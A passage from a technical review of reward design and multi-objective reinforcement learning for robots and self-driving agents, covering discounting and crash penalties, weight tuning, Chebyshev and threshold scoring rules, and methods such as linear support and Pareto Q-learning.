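Discounting shrinks the penalty for a crash that comes late. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash 200 steps ahead counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of its penalty. Suppose fast mode yields its 20 points at once and any crash comes 200 steps later. A penalty of 20,000 shrinks to about 2,680, so the robot will choose fast mode at a crash risk of up to 0.75%, compared with 0.1% without discounting.

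The length of a time step matters as much as γ, because the discount applies at every step. One paper in the review used γ = 0.9 at ten steps a second, a common rate in CARLA. A crash two seconds (20 steps) ahead therefore counted for 12% of its penalty. At 60 km/h, the car would cover about 33 metres in that time.

Designers sometimes lower γ on purpose. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments in SafeLife, a grid game for measuring the side effects of an agent's actions. In one task the agent earns points for building patterns of cells. An agent that is still exploring usually destroys these patterns by accident later in the same run. With a higher γ, that loss would have cancelled the reward and the agent would not have built anything, so the experimenters set γ to 0.97. But at 0.97, harm 200 steps later counts for only 0.2% of its undiscounted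 value, whether it is a ruined pattern or an injury.

Many designers penalise the agent for every step so that it hurries, but if a crash ends the run and stops these penalties, crashing early can score better than finishing. A delivery robot that loses one point a second and has 600 seconds to go would save 100 points by driving into the nearest wall if the crash penalty were 500. Without discounting, the crash penalty must exceed the total step penalty on the longest route to prevent this. With γ = 0.99 and one-second steps, all future step penalties add up to at most 100 points, so the robot has no reason to crash at once. Designers therefore need to check the crash penalty, step penalty and discount factor together.

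A reward that runs out causes a related problem. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent mainly on the percentage of its route that it completed. In nuPlan, a simulator with scenes of exactly 15 seconds, the car could finish its route before the scene ended, and after that a crash didn't reduce its reward. The agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. The researchers fixed this with a survival bonus, which spreads 60 of the 100 available points evenly over the 15 seconds. A car that crashes halfway through the scene now loses 30 points of bonus, however far along its route it is.

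Rare crashes are also hard to learn from, because the agent may need many trips to encounter one. With a crash probability of 0.001 and a penalty of 40,000, twice the break-even value, fast mode loses an average of 20 points a trip, so the robot should avoid it. But a batch of 1,000 fast trips has a 37% chance of containing no crash, and an agent learning from such a batch would estimate that fast mode is 20 points a trip better. Raising the penalty further doesn't reduce that chance and only widens the gap between estimates from batches with a crash and batches without one.

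A collision penalty also gives no signal about near misses. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. The reward penalized collisions and each step taken, so the path with the highest return skims the pillars, and the arm learned to pass them with 9.6 mm of clearance. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 3 cm to 5.5 cm, the arm reached its goal without a collision in fewer than 10% of runs. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

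Penalizing the arm for coming within 8 cm of a pillar worked much better. The clearance rose to 47.9 mm and the success rate stayed above 88% for every pillar size tested, although the path became about 19% longer. Knox and colleagues list rewards for keeping a distance among their examples of shaping, and Hao acknowledges that the extra term changes which policy is best, which was its purpose. The arm trained only with narrow pillars, so a reward based purely on collisions gave it no reason to leave room for wider ones. The evidence comes from one simulated task, but it is a fair argument against treating every shaping term as a mistake.

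### Penalties so large that the robot stands still

A low crash penalty permits reckless driving, but under a high one an untrained robot learns not to drive, because it crashes often. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, standing still earns none and a crash loses 20,000. Driving beats standing still only if the robot crashes on fewer than about 0.5% of trips. An untrained robot that crashes on 10% of trips loses an average of 1,910 points a trip, so it will soon stop driving and can't get the practice that would make it safe.

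In experiments, large safety penalties have caused agents to stop doing their task. *Trajectory First (2025)* greatly increased the collision penalty in a task where a robot has to press a button. Domino, an existing method that trains a set of diverse policies, then produced robots that never touched the button, with returns near zero. In the SafeLife task of removing patterns, Weights & Biases found that the side-effect penalty had little effect until it reached about 0.35. Above that value, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell to almost nothing only later, because the agent had stopped doing the task, so no setting gave both good performance and safety.

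In SafeLife's harder pattern-building task, every agent in the sweep scored worse than a dummy agent that takes no action. The score was 75 times the reward minus 200 times the side effects. Under the testers' weights, doing nothing was the best available policy, so an agent's inactivity doesn't always mean that training failed.

Knox and colleagues accept that large penalties can trap a learner in this way, but they reject the usual conclusion that the penalty should be small, because a penalty that suits a beginner is too low for a skilled driver. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They tested neither proposal. *Trajectory First* supports the idea of a good starting point. Its method finds promising movements and then trains policies from there, and with the same inflated penalty,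 all of its policies pressed the button.

### Tuning by trial and error

Engineers seldom calculate any of these trade-offs. Knox and colleagues learned from researchers how the reward was designed in eight cases, and all eight followed the routine that Felten describes, adjusting the weights or terms of a sum until the trained agent satisfied the designers. This routine catches gross errors, and Knox and colleagues suspect it is why they found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers.

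Knox and colleagues object that the weights end up fitted to one learning algorithm and one training length. Designers often train longer once they have settled on a reward, and the longer run may produce behaviour they never saw while tuning. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the one used for tuning. They see two legitimate uses of trial-and-error tuning: adjusting separate shaping terms, and correcting the reward when a robot's behaviour reveals that the designer had misunderstood the task. In 2021 they knew of no research on the consequences of such tuning. Booth, Knox and others later studied it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), where the dangers given in the subtitle are overfitting and invalid task specifications.

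More recent measurements support the concern about overfitting. Roach, a popular driving reward, adds up terms for speed, position and direction. When Jaeger and colleagues trained an agent on it in batches of 256 samples, the agent got a driving score of 34 out of 100. When they used batches of 1,024 with the same weights, a change most engineers would regard as a technical detail, the score was 2. Training had got stuck with the car not driving on many routes, where it still collected points for position and direction.

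*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences (2026)* reports a milder case, in which no single weight was best at every step size. The method steers a trained robot policy towards a preference, using a weight and a step size. A weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8, but performance fell to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the large step size but did worse at the smallest one.

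Changing one weight at a time can also show whether a small change would make performance drop sharply. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance (2025)*, a car that had to recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle succeeded in 81.8% of runs with a safety weight of 0.8 and a progress weight of 0.2. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, apparently because the car became too cautious to complete the manoeuvre. Halving the progress weight also lowered it. Each test used 100 runs, so chance alone could move a rate near 80% by several points.

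*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction (2025)* found that, in simulated arm movements, the safe range for one reward weight depends on how the designer measures another term. The arm could fail its task when the weight on distance to the target was 1 or less under one formula for muscular effort, but only when it was 0.2 or less under another. An engineer who copied a weight of 0.5 from a project using the second formula to one using the first could break a working controller without noticing that the units of effort had changed.

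There may be no single correct weight, even for a fixed machine. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones with a proximity coefficient that gives some control over the balance between speed and finishing. In simulated four-drone races, drones trained alone flew the fastest laps and took the most first places, but failed to finish most races. Their crashes may be worth it if only first place counts, but not if every finisher scores points.

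### Taking the units out

One remedy for the units problem is to rescale every objective to the same range. In the delivery example, the designer could set the worst available result on each objective to 0 and the best to 1. A becomes (1, 0), B (0.4, 0.4) and C (0, 1), whether the designer counts collisions singly or in tens. Equal weights again give a tie between A and C.

But how much a collision counts now depends on which policies are available. Suppose the designer adds a policy D with 13 deliveries an hour and 40 collisions. The range of collisions grows from 10 to 40, so each one counts for a quarter as much, while the range of deliveries hardly changes. With equal weights, A now scores 0.83 and C and D both score 0.5, so adding a terrible policy that nobody would choose has turned a tie into a clear decision for fast driving. A learning robot tries many terrible policies early in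 training, so a designer who normalises by observed results should fix the range in advance.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues remove the units inside the learning algorithm. Their method, MO-MPO, keeps a separate estimate Qₖ(s, a) of the return on each objective k after taking action a in state s. It then works out how each objective alone would change the current policy:

qₖ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ)

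Actions that are good for objective k become more likely. The algorithm sets ηₖ so that the new probabilities stay within a fixed distance εₖ of the old ones, then trains one policy to imitate all the qₖ. If the designer multiplies the rewards for one objective by 20, Qₖ and ηₖ both become 20 times larger, so the new probabilities stay the same. The designer chooses the εₖ instead of weights, and a larger εₖ gives objective k more influence on each update.

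In the three-action test, this agent made the same choices after the multiplication by 20. The researchers also trained a simulated humanoid to run while saving energy, and compared the methods by hypervolume, the area of results that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point. With the original energy penalty, MO-MPO scored 5.9 million and weighted sums scored 5.0 million. With a penalty ten times larger, MO-MPO led by 69 million to 26 million because the weighted-sum policies no longer ran well. On a real robot arm that had to insert a peg without pressing too hard, MO-MPO improved both objectives throughout training, while two weighted sums each concentrated on one objective at first. The robot-arm comparison used only one training run per setting.

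MO-MPO solves the unit problem, but no formula converts a pair of ε values into seconds per crash, so a designer has to measure the indifference point on the trained robot. Scale invariance also cancels deliberate changes to the penalty. If a safety team decides that crashes are 20 times worse than it had thought and raises the penalty from 1,000 to 20,000, a robot with a separate crash objective will behave as before unless somebody also changes ε. Expressing every outcome in money, which Knox and colleagues suggest for driving, would keep the price of a crash visible.

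### Multiplying instead of adding

Jaeger and colleagues avoid most of the sum. The reward at each step in CaRL is

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route completed in that step, so a full route is worth 100 points. Each factor p lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the reward while the car is breaking a rule. The speeding factor is 0.5 at 4 km/h over the limit and 0 at 8 km/h over, which leaves no reward. Coming too close to a collision halves the reward for the next 500 simulator steps. A serious violation, such as a collision or running a red light, ends the run, and T subtracts one more point for a collision or a red light.

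This design removes some of the faults described above. A car standing still gets no reward, whereas the Roach reward function rewards it for standing at a red light, and some agents trained on Roach learned to wait at green lights for the next red. The factors have no units, although their sizes still depend on a judgement about how bad each violation is. The formula produces one number per step, so every standard learning algorithm can use it.

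Under CaRL, a car that crashes loses one point plus the points left on its route, which is about 91 points after a tenth of the route but only 6 after 95% of it. A car that crashes halfway still scores 49 points and a parked car scores none, so CaRL fails the same check as the seven older driving rewards. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the one-point penalty, T, small so that, early in training, the agent would not lose points for starting to drive.

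The trained car is nevertheless much safer than its predecessors. On a set of CARLA routes with dangerous situations, CaRL reached a driving score of 64, against 22 for Roach with its original settings. Its pedestrian collision rate was 0.01, against Roach's 0.45, and its vehicle collision rate was 0.36, against 2.42. Multiplication alone can't explain most of this difference, because CaRL trained on 300 million samples and Roach on 10 million. With equal amounts of data, CaRL's reward scored 21 and Roach's 34 when batches were small, but 38 and 2 when they were large. The new reward's main advantage is that it lets engineers train with large batches, and so with far more data.

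The driving score multiplies route completion by penalties for infractions, so it resembles CaRL's reward. On nuPlan, where the official score includes a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, the order reversed. Jaeger and colleagues trained a version whose reward added these terms in the official proportions, using twice the data, and the score in traffic that doesn't react to the car rose from 91.3 to 93.9. The collision score barely changed, from 97.4 to 97.2, while comfort rose from 89 to 97. They don't recommend the additive version in general, because in preliminary CARLA tests it made agents worse by rewarding them for not driving. In nuPlan the car starts each scene at the speed of a human driver, so it couldn't easily stand still.

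## Scoring rules that are not weighted sums

A company that wants policy B needs a score that can charge a different price for different collisions. The best-known option is Chebyshev scalarisation. Its ideal point z combines the best available result on each objective. For the delivery robot these are A's 12 deliveries an hour and C's zero collisions, so z = (12, 0), which no policy reaches. The score of a policy π is its largest weighted shortfall from z,

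maxᵢ wᵢ × |zᵢ − Vᵢ(π)|

and the lowest score wins. With equal weights of 0.5:

| Policy | Shortfall in deliveries | Shortfall in safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 5 |

B wins for any weight on deliveries between 0.375 and 0.625. On a plot of the two objectives, the points that beat a given score fill a rectangle with one corner at the ideal point. The rectangle can reach into a dent in the front, which the straight line of a weighted sum cannot do.

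### Problems with the largest shortfall

*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) brought the rule into reinforcement learning from evolutionary computation. A learning agent doesn't know the ideal point in advance, so the paper's algorithm uses the best value found so far on each objective, plus a small constant τ. This means the target moves during training. Suppose the robot has discovered only B and C, and ignore τ. The ideal point is then (6, 0), B scores 3 and C scores 2, so C wins. Once the robot discovers A, the ideal point moves to (12, 0) and B wins. Discovering A has changed the robot's choice between B and C, even though the robot doesn't use A.

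The score also depends only on the worst shortfall. A policy with 6 deliveries an hour and five collisions dominates B, but at equal weights both score 3, so an algorithm may return B. The weights still depend on units. If the designer counts collisions in tens, A scores 0.5, B scores 3 and C scores 5, so A, the most dangerous policy, is selected again.

A smooth version of the rule replaces the maximum with

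μ log( Σᵢ exp( wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/μ ) )

where μ sets the amount of smoothing. Every objective now has some influence on the score, so a dominated policy can no longer tie with the one that dominates it. The formula also has no kink at the point where the worst objective changes, which helps algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. With μ = 1, B scores 3.69 and A and C both score 5.01, so B still wins. But heavy smoothing turns the rule back into something close to a weighted sum. At μ = 10, A and C score 9.74 and B scores 9.93. B loses whenever μ is above about 6.1, so the designer has one more number to set, and a poor choice brings back the original problem.

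### Safety first, up to a threshold

Another rule, thresholded lexicographic ordering, uses no weights. It compares policies on safety first, but treats all those that meet a threshold as equally safe and compares only those on speed. Van Moffaert and colleagues trace a method of this kind to a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. With a limit of six collisions per run, B and C both qualify, and B ranks higher because it makes 6 deliveries an hour while C makes 2.

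The ordering is easy to explain to a city council, but it makes no trade-offs near the threshold. If the limit drops from six collisions to five, the robot switches from B to C and loses two thirds of its deliveries. Among policies that meet the limit, extra safety is at most a tie-breaker, so a policy with 6.1 deliveries and six collisions beats one with 6 deliveries and none. If no policy meets the limit, the robot will give up any number of deliveries to get from 7.0 collisions to 6.9. Removing the threshold makes things worse, because safety then decides every comparison except exact ties, and C always wins.

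Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, prefer a smooth curve that gives diminishing credit for gains on an objective and exponentially growing penalties for losses. They report that an agent solved a toy problem called BreakableBottles faster with this rule than with a safety threshold, though this result is self-reported and comes from one small task. They also warn that with many objectives and cautious settings an agent might never act, which also happened with very large crash penalties in the button-pressing task. A commenter on their essay suggests combining the two approaches by ranking safety objectives above performance objectives and using smooth trade-offs within each group.

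### Averaging before scoring, or scoring before averaging

With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the designer scores each run and averages the scores, or averages the runs and scores the result. With any other rule it can. Write G for the vector return of one run and u for the utility function. The two possible goals are

- utility of the average: u( E[G] ), which researchers call the scalarised expected return
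- average of the utility: E[ u(G) ], the expected scalarised return

Suppose we compare B with the coin toss between A and C, and count a run as acceptable if the robot makes at least six deliveries an hour and has at most six collisions.

| Policy | Average result | Does the average pass? | Share of runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (6, −6) | Yes | 100% |
| Coin toss between A and C | (7, −5) | Yes | 0% |

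The coin toss passes only when the rule is applied to the average, which no single run resembles. Chebyshev scalarisation has the same weakness. With equal weights, the coin toss scores 2.5 on averages, better than B's 3, but 5 in every individual run. A designer who adopts the Chebyshev rule to get B will therefore get a mixture of A and C if the agent may randomise and the algorithm scores averages.

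Roijers and colleagues give an example in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but scores zero in every run. This happens when the scoring rule multiplies the two returns and every run earns zero on one objective or the other.

Which order is right depends on who experiences the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and delay with a patient who has a treatment once and cares about that one outcome. According to Hayes and colleagues, multi-objective reinforcement learning mostly scores the average, while game theory mostly scores each outcome. The field's usual practice of scoring the average is therefore a poor fit for a robot whose permit depends on each run.

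Mertens and colleagues add a third option, applying the utility function at every time step and summing the results. This suits scoring car collisions, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps aren't as harmful as one heavy crash.

They tested all three options on an invented scheduling problem. Three workers of different skill share three toxic tasks for 30 days. A worker's daily dose depends on the task's toxicity, the worker's skill and some noise. S-shaped utility curves penalise doses above about 25 a day or 400 a month.

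- With utility per day, the learned schedule kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills. By the problem's formula, this gives the most skilled worker about 17.5 a day, which is under the daily limit but adds up to 525 a month.
- With utility per month, the schedule rotated the workers and kept all three near 400, although some exceeded the daily limit at times.
- With utility of the long-run average, the schedule protected two workers and gave the least experienced one far more exposure.

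When the researchers multiplied all three utilities together, the schedule put the least experienced worker on the most toxic task even more often. They ran each experiment with only three random seeds. They also used a different algorithm for each goal, so some of the differences in the results may come from the algorithms.

The shape of the curve probably contributed to the sacrifice too. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat far above the limit, so once one worker's dose is very high, adding to it barely changes the score. A pass-or-fail rule for a robot has the same defect. If a run has already failed by the seventh collision, an eighth doesn't lower its score, so the robot has no incentive to avoid it.

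### Why Q-learning needs rewards that add up

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Like the Bellman equation, this relies on a return being a sum, which can be split into past and future. Whatever the robot has already earned is the same for every action it could take now, so it can ignore the past and compare future returns. A non-linear utility function can't be split this way, because u(past + future) is generally different from u(past) + u(future). As Hayes and colleagues note, this invalidates the Bellman equation.

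The Chebyshev version of Q-learning keeps one estimate per objective and chooses the action whose estimates have the lowest Chebyshev score. Those estimates cover only the rewards still to come, so the chosen action can give the whole run a worse score. Suppose an urgent order makes the robot drive fast for the first half of a run, which adds (6, −5) to its total. In the second half it can drive fast again for another (6, −5), or slowly for (1, 0). With equal weights of 0.5 and a fixed ideal point of (12, 0), driving fast scores 3 on the second half alone and driving slowly scores 5.5, so the robot drives fast. It finishes the run at (12, −10), with a score of 5. If it had driven slowly, it would have finished at (7, −5), with a score of 2.5.

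The usual remedy is to add the rewards earned so far to the state. The robot can then learn one action for a street when it has had no collisions and another when it has had six. But the table grows quickly. To apply the rule of 6 deliveries an hour and six collisions to a run of 1,000 hours, the robot must distinguish 6,001 delivery counts (from 0 to "6,000 or more") and eight collision counts (from 0 to "seven or more"). Each original state becomes about 48,000 states, and tracking the time left adds more.

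Remembering the current run is not enough when the rule applies to an average over runs. If the robot is allowed an average of six collisions per run, whether it can drive fast in the current run depends on how it behaves in all its other runs, which it can't observe during the current one.

### Why estimated scores are biased

Policy-gradient methods don't need a table of values that add up. They adjust the parameters of a neural network in the direction that raises the score u(V), and the chain rule gives that direction:

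∇u(V) = Σᵢ (∂u/∂Vᵢ) × ∇Vᵢ

Each factor ∂u/∂Vᵢ acts as a weight, so the algorithm in effect follows a weighted sum whose weights change with the policy's current results. To calculate these weights, the algorithm has to estimate V from a batch of runs. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that the resulting weights are biased even if the estimate of V is unbiased.

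Suppose the company's loss is the cube of the average number of collisions, and the robot tosses a coin to choose between A and C. The average is 5 collisions, so the loss rises at a rate of 3 × 5² = 75 per extra collision. An algorithm that estimates this rate from one run gets 0 after a slow run and 300 after a fast one. These estimates average 150, twice the true rate. With batches of ten runs, they average 82.5. A weighted sum has no such bias, because its weights stay the same whatever the batch contains.

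The bias increases the number of samples needed for learning. Ganesh and Aggarwal study concave utility functions, which give diminishing returns, and count the samples an algorithm needs to get within ε of the best score. For ordinary reinforcement learning, this number grows as 1/ε². For concave utilities, earlier policy-gradient results needed 1/ε⁴. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples at the first rate and 10,000 times as many at the second. The extra samples are needed because the guaranteed bound on the bias shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so every update needs a large batch.

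Their correction, a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, imitates a large batch at low cost:

1. Estimate the weights from a single run.
2. Draw a random level q, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
3. Collect 2^q runs and calculate how much the estimate changes when the batch grows from half of these runs to all of them.
4. Multiply the change by 2^q, to make up for how rarely high levels occur, and add it to the first estimate. If 2^q exceeds a preset maximum, skip the correction.

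On average, the corrections add up to the estimate that the largest permitted batch would give. With a maximum of 1,024 runs, the method uses about ten runs per estimate but has the bias of a batch of 1,024. The individual estimates are noisier, but Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that the total number of runs needed again grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. If the utility function is smooth enough, the bias is inversely proportional to the batch size, and the algorithm reaches the same rate without the corrections. This is true of the cube, whose excess is 75 divided by the number of runs.

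These theorems assume that the weights change gradually as V changes. Under the plain Chebyshev rule, the weights jump when a different objective becomes the worst, so the guarantees don't cover it. They do cover the smooth version, but they weaken as μ gets smaller because its curve bends more sharply. The results are purely mathematical. They apply to the utility of the average, so they don't help a designer who wants every run to be acceptable.

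### Tests on a treasure hunt

The standard test of these rules is Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures. The treasures range in value from 1 to 124, the more valuable ones are farther away, and each move loses a point on a separate time objective. The front is concave along its whole length, so a weighted sum should find only its two ends. Van Moffaert and colleagues found that their weighted-sum agents learned only those two policies, while their Chebyshev agents learned eight of the ten. In a harder task, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley and the full front has 470 policies, 64 sets of weights produced 38 non-dominated policies with the Chebyshev rule and 25 with weighted sums.

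They also report, as an advantage, that the Chebyshev rule found six different treasures with one fixed set of weights. But one table of estimates gives only one greedy policy at a time, so the six must come from different moments in training or from different trials. An engineer who sets the weights to get a particular behaviour would want the agent to settle on it.

A later replication, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025), was less favourable. It ran both rules on the same task with 11 evenly spaced sets of weights and averaged the results over ten random seeds. It also tested Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs in a single training run.

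| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The Chebyshev method's third solution varied between runs. Both scalarised methods often found further solutions during training and then lost them. The methods' hypervolumes differ little because the two end points alone cover 97% of the area, so someone comparing only hypervolumes could miss that one method offers no compromises.

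The one solution that Pareto Q-learning missed, the treasure worth 24, may not belong on the front. It takes 13 moves to reach, and Shah and Jeewa's discount factor of 0.9 reduces its value to 24 × 0.9¹² = 6.78. On the standard map, the treasure worth 16 takes nine moves and has a discounted value of 16 × 0.9⁸ = 6.89, so it is both closer and worth more. Van Moffaert and colleagues used the same discount factor, and their Chebyshev agents almost never found the treasure worth 24 either. They attributed this to the coarse spacing of the weights, but discounting is a simpler explanation.

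The ranking changed in Four-Room, a larger grid world in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38 and the Chebyshev rule reached 49. Shah and Jeewa call this almost double, though it is 46% more. Their text lists 14 solutions for the weighted sum and 11 for Chebyshev, while their table lists 12 and 9, but the weighted sum leads in both. The true front for this task is unknown. The researchers couldn't run Pareto Q-learning because its table would have been too large, so their preference for methods of that type is based only on Deep Sea Treasure.

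Shah and Jeewa hypothesise that scalarisation functions favour certain regions of the solution space. On Deep Sea Treasure, the shape of the front is enough to explain why the weighted sum does this. For the Chebyshev rule, the coarse weights, the moving ideal point and the neglect of past rewards could all contribute, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

### Whether one reward is enough

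Two 2021 papers bear on whether a single reward could produce the same behaviour as a non-linear rule. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues show from the text of the first paper that Silver's group meant reward as a single number. Silver's group held that such a number can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences, and regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases.

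Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single number is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles it. They object that weighted combinations miss some trade-offs, and that no single number can represent a strict priority of one objective over another. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt almost at once when its priorities change, which is hard for an agent trained on a total. As biological evidence, they point out that pain requires an immediate response, while the response to hunger can be delayed for hours or days. They accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitating others and acquiring knowledge.

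In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) address part of this dispute with a theorem about Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They prove that a single Markovian reward can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Such a reward therefore can't reproduce strict priority, thresholds or ranking by the worst objective, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. They also show that a Markovian reward can't express the usual kinds of risk aversion, contrary to what Silver's group claimed.

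In the delivery robot example, the Chebyshev rule, applied to averages, rates a coin toss between A and C above both A and C. No single reward can reproduce that ranking, because the coin toss's expected return under any reward is the average of the returns for A and C, so it can't be higher than both.

A reader of the essay by Smith and colleagues asked whether their method was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. One can always call u(V) a single objective for judging whole policies, but according to the theorem, a designer cannot break it down into the single-step rewards that standard algorithms need.

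The theorem covers only whether a reward can rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal, so a designer who already knew B could reward the robot for doing what B does. They consider the full ranking more relevant because robots seldom find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones that training produces.

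The theorem also keeps the set of states fixed. If the state includes the robot's deliveries and collisions so far, a single reward can express the pass-or-fail rule by giving one point at the end of each acceptable run. Mertens and colleagues credit Cai and colleagues with a general construction of this kind for utilities that apply to single runs. The construction doesn't extend to rules about averages. Even if the state records the whole run so far, any reward that rates A and C equally must give the coin toss between them the same rating.

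## Learning many trade-offs at once

A scoring rule, linear or not, produces one policy, so the designer must choose the trade-off before training. If the city later tightens its limit on collisions, the robot must train again. Multi-policy methods learn a set of policies, and the owner picks one after seeing what each achieves. A convex coverage set, such as A and C for the delivery robot, is enough for owners who use weighted sums. An owner with the permit rule needs B, which requires a method that covers the whole Pareto front of deterministic policies.

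### One training run per set of weights

The simplest method trains a separate policy for every point on a grid of weights. With steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 runs, three need 66 and six need 3,003. At an hour per run, the six-objective grid would take 125 days on one machine. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, call separate training for each set of weights "inefficient and impractical".

In the delivery example, all 11 runs return A or C. But a grid can miss part of the convex coverage set. For example, it would miss a policy that scores highest only at weights between 0.42 and 0.48, because that range lies between two grid points. A finer grid makes such misses rarer but requires more runs.

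### Linear support: train only where policies tie

Linear support chooses each new set of weights from the results of earlier runs. Because the best achievable score is convex and piecewise linear in the weights, the shortfall from a missing policy is largest at a corner weight, where the best known policies tie. The method has four steps:

1. Train once with all the weight on each objective.
2. Find the corner weights of the policies known so far.
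3. At each corner, calculate the most that an unknown policy could add to the score, and train at the corner where this is largest.
4. If the run finds a better policy, add it to the set and recalculate the corners. Stop when no corner yields an improvement.

The two-state problem from Lu and colleagues illustrates one full iteration. Its deterministic policies are worth (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5). Training at the two extreme weights finds (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2). With weight w on the first objective, these score 8.5 − 4.5w and 2 + 10.5w, so they tie at w = 6.5/15, or about 0.433, where both score 6.55. The best score is 8.5 at w = 0 and 12.5 at w = 1. Because the best score is convex in w, it can't rise above the straight line between those two points, which passes through 10.23 at this corner. An undiscovered policy could therefore improve the score there by at most 3.68.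 The method trains at w = 0.433 and finds (6.5, 8), which scores 7.35.

The new policy creates corners at w = 1/6 and w = 1/2. By the same calculation, the possible gain is at most 0.31 at the first and 0.71 at the second, so the method tries w = 1/2 next.

| Run | Weight on the first objective | Best known score there | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | (4, 8.5), score 8.5 |
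| 2 | 1 | none | (12.5, 2), score 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 6.55 | (6.5, 8), score 7.35 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.25 | no improvement |
| 5 | 0.167 | 7.75 | no improvement |

After five runs the convex coverage set is complete. An engineer who could tolerate a loss of 0.71 at the worst weights could have stopped after three. With two objectives, completing a set of N policies takes 2N − 1 runs if every run finds the best policy for its weights. Deep learning doesn't guarantee this, and a run that gets stuck looks the same as a run at a corner where no better policy exists.

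For the delivery robot, linear support finds C and A at the extremes, trains once more at w = 0.5 and stops without finding B. Li and colleagues also point out that with two objectives, an engineer can draw the front achievable by randomising between policies by joining neighbouring policies with straight lines, but with three or more, the list of policies doesn't show which ones to join.

### Reusing old policies at new weights

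Each run of linear support can start from what earlier runs learned. Generalised policy improvement does this without any new training. For every old policy πᵢ, it needs the vector Qᵢ(s, a), the expected return on each objective after taking action a in state s and following πᵢ from then on. Given new weights w, the agent looks for the action with the highest score under any of the old policies:

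π′(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ w · Qᵢ(s, a)

If the Q values are exact, the new policy scores at least as well as every old one in every state. This is because choosing the best next action and then following the best old policy can't be worse than following that old policy from the start. The agent repeats this choice at every step, which can't lower the score.

In the two-state problem, suppose the agent has learned only the policies worth (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2). The next state doesn't depend on the action, so future rewards are the same for both actions and only the immediate rewards matter. At w = 0.433, the first action scores higher than the second in both states, by 3.27 to 2.73 in s₀ and 4.90 to 3.30 in s₁. The agent therefore takes the first action in both states, which is the missing policy worth (6.5, 8). When actions affect later states, as they usually do, the combined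 policy is only a good starting point for training.

In 2023, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues combined this technique with linear support. Their algorithm estimates how much generalised policy improvement would gain at each corner weight, then trains at the weight with the largest estimated gain. It still targets a convex coverage set, so it saves training time but doesn't find B either.

### Pareto Q-learning: sets of vectors in place of single values

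Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé published in 2014, avoids weights during learning. In place of Q-learning's single number for each state and action, it stores a set of vectors, one for each worthwhile way of continuing:

Qset(s, a) = r(s, a) ⊕ γ ND( all vectors in Qset(s′, a′), for every a′ )

ND removes the dominated vectors, and ⊕ adds the reward to each vector that remains. The number of vectors changes during learning, so the algorithm can't average old and new sets entry by entry. Instead, it keeps the average reward and the set of future vectors separately.

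The robot from the earlier example drives fast or slowly in each half of a run, adding (6, −5) or (1, 0) to its total. At half-time, the set of possible totals for the second half is {(6, −5), (1, 0)}. Over the whole run, driving fast first gives {(12, −10), (7, −5)} and driving slowly first gives {(7, −5), (2, 0)}. None of the three distinct vectors dominates another, so the robot keeps them all.

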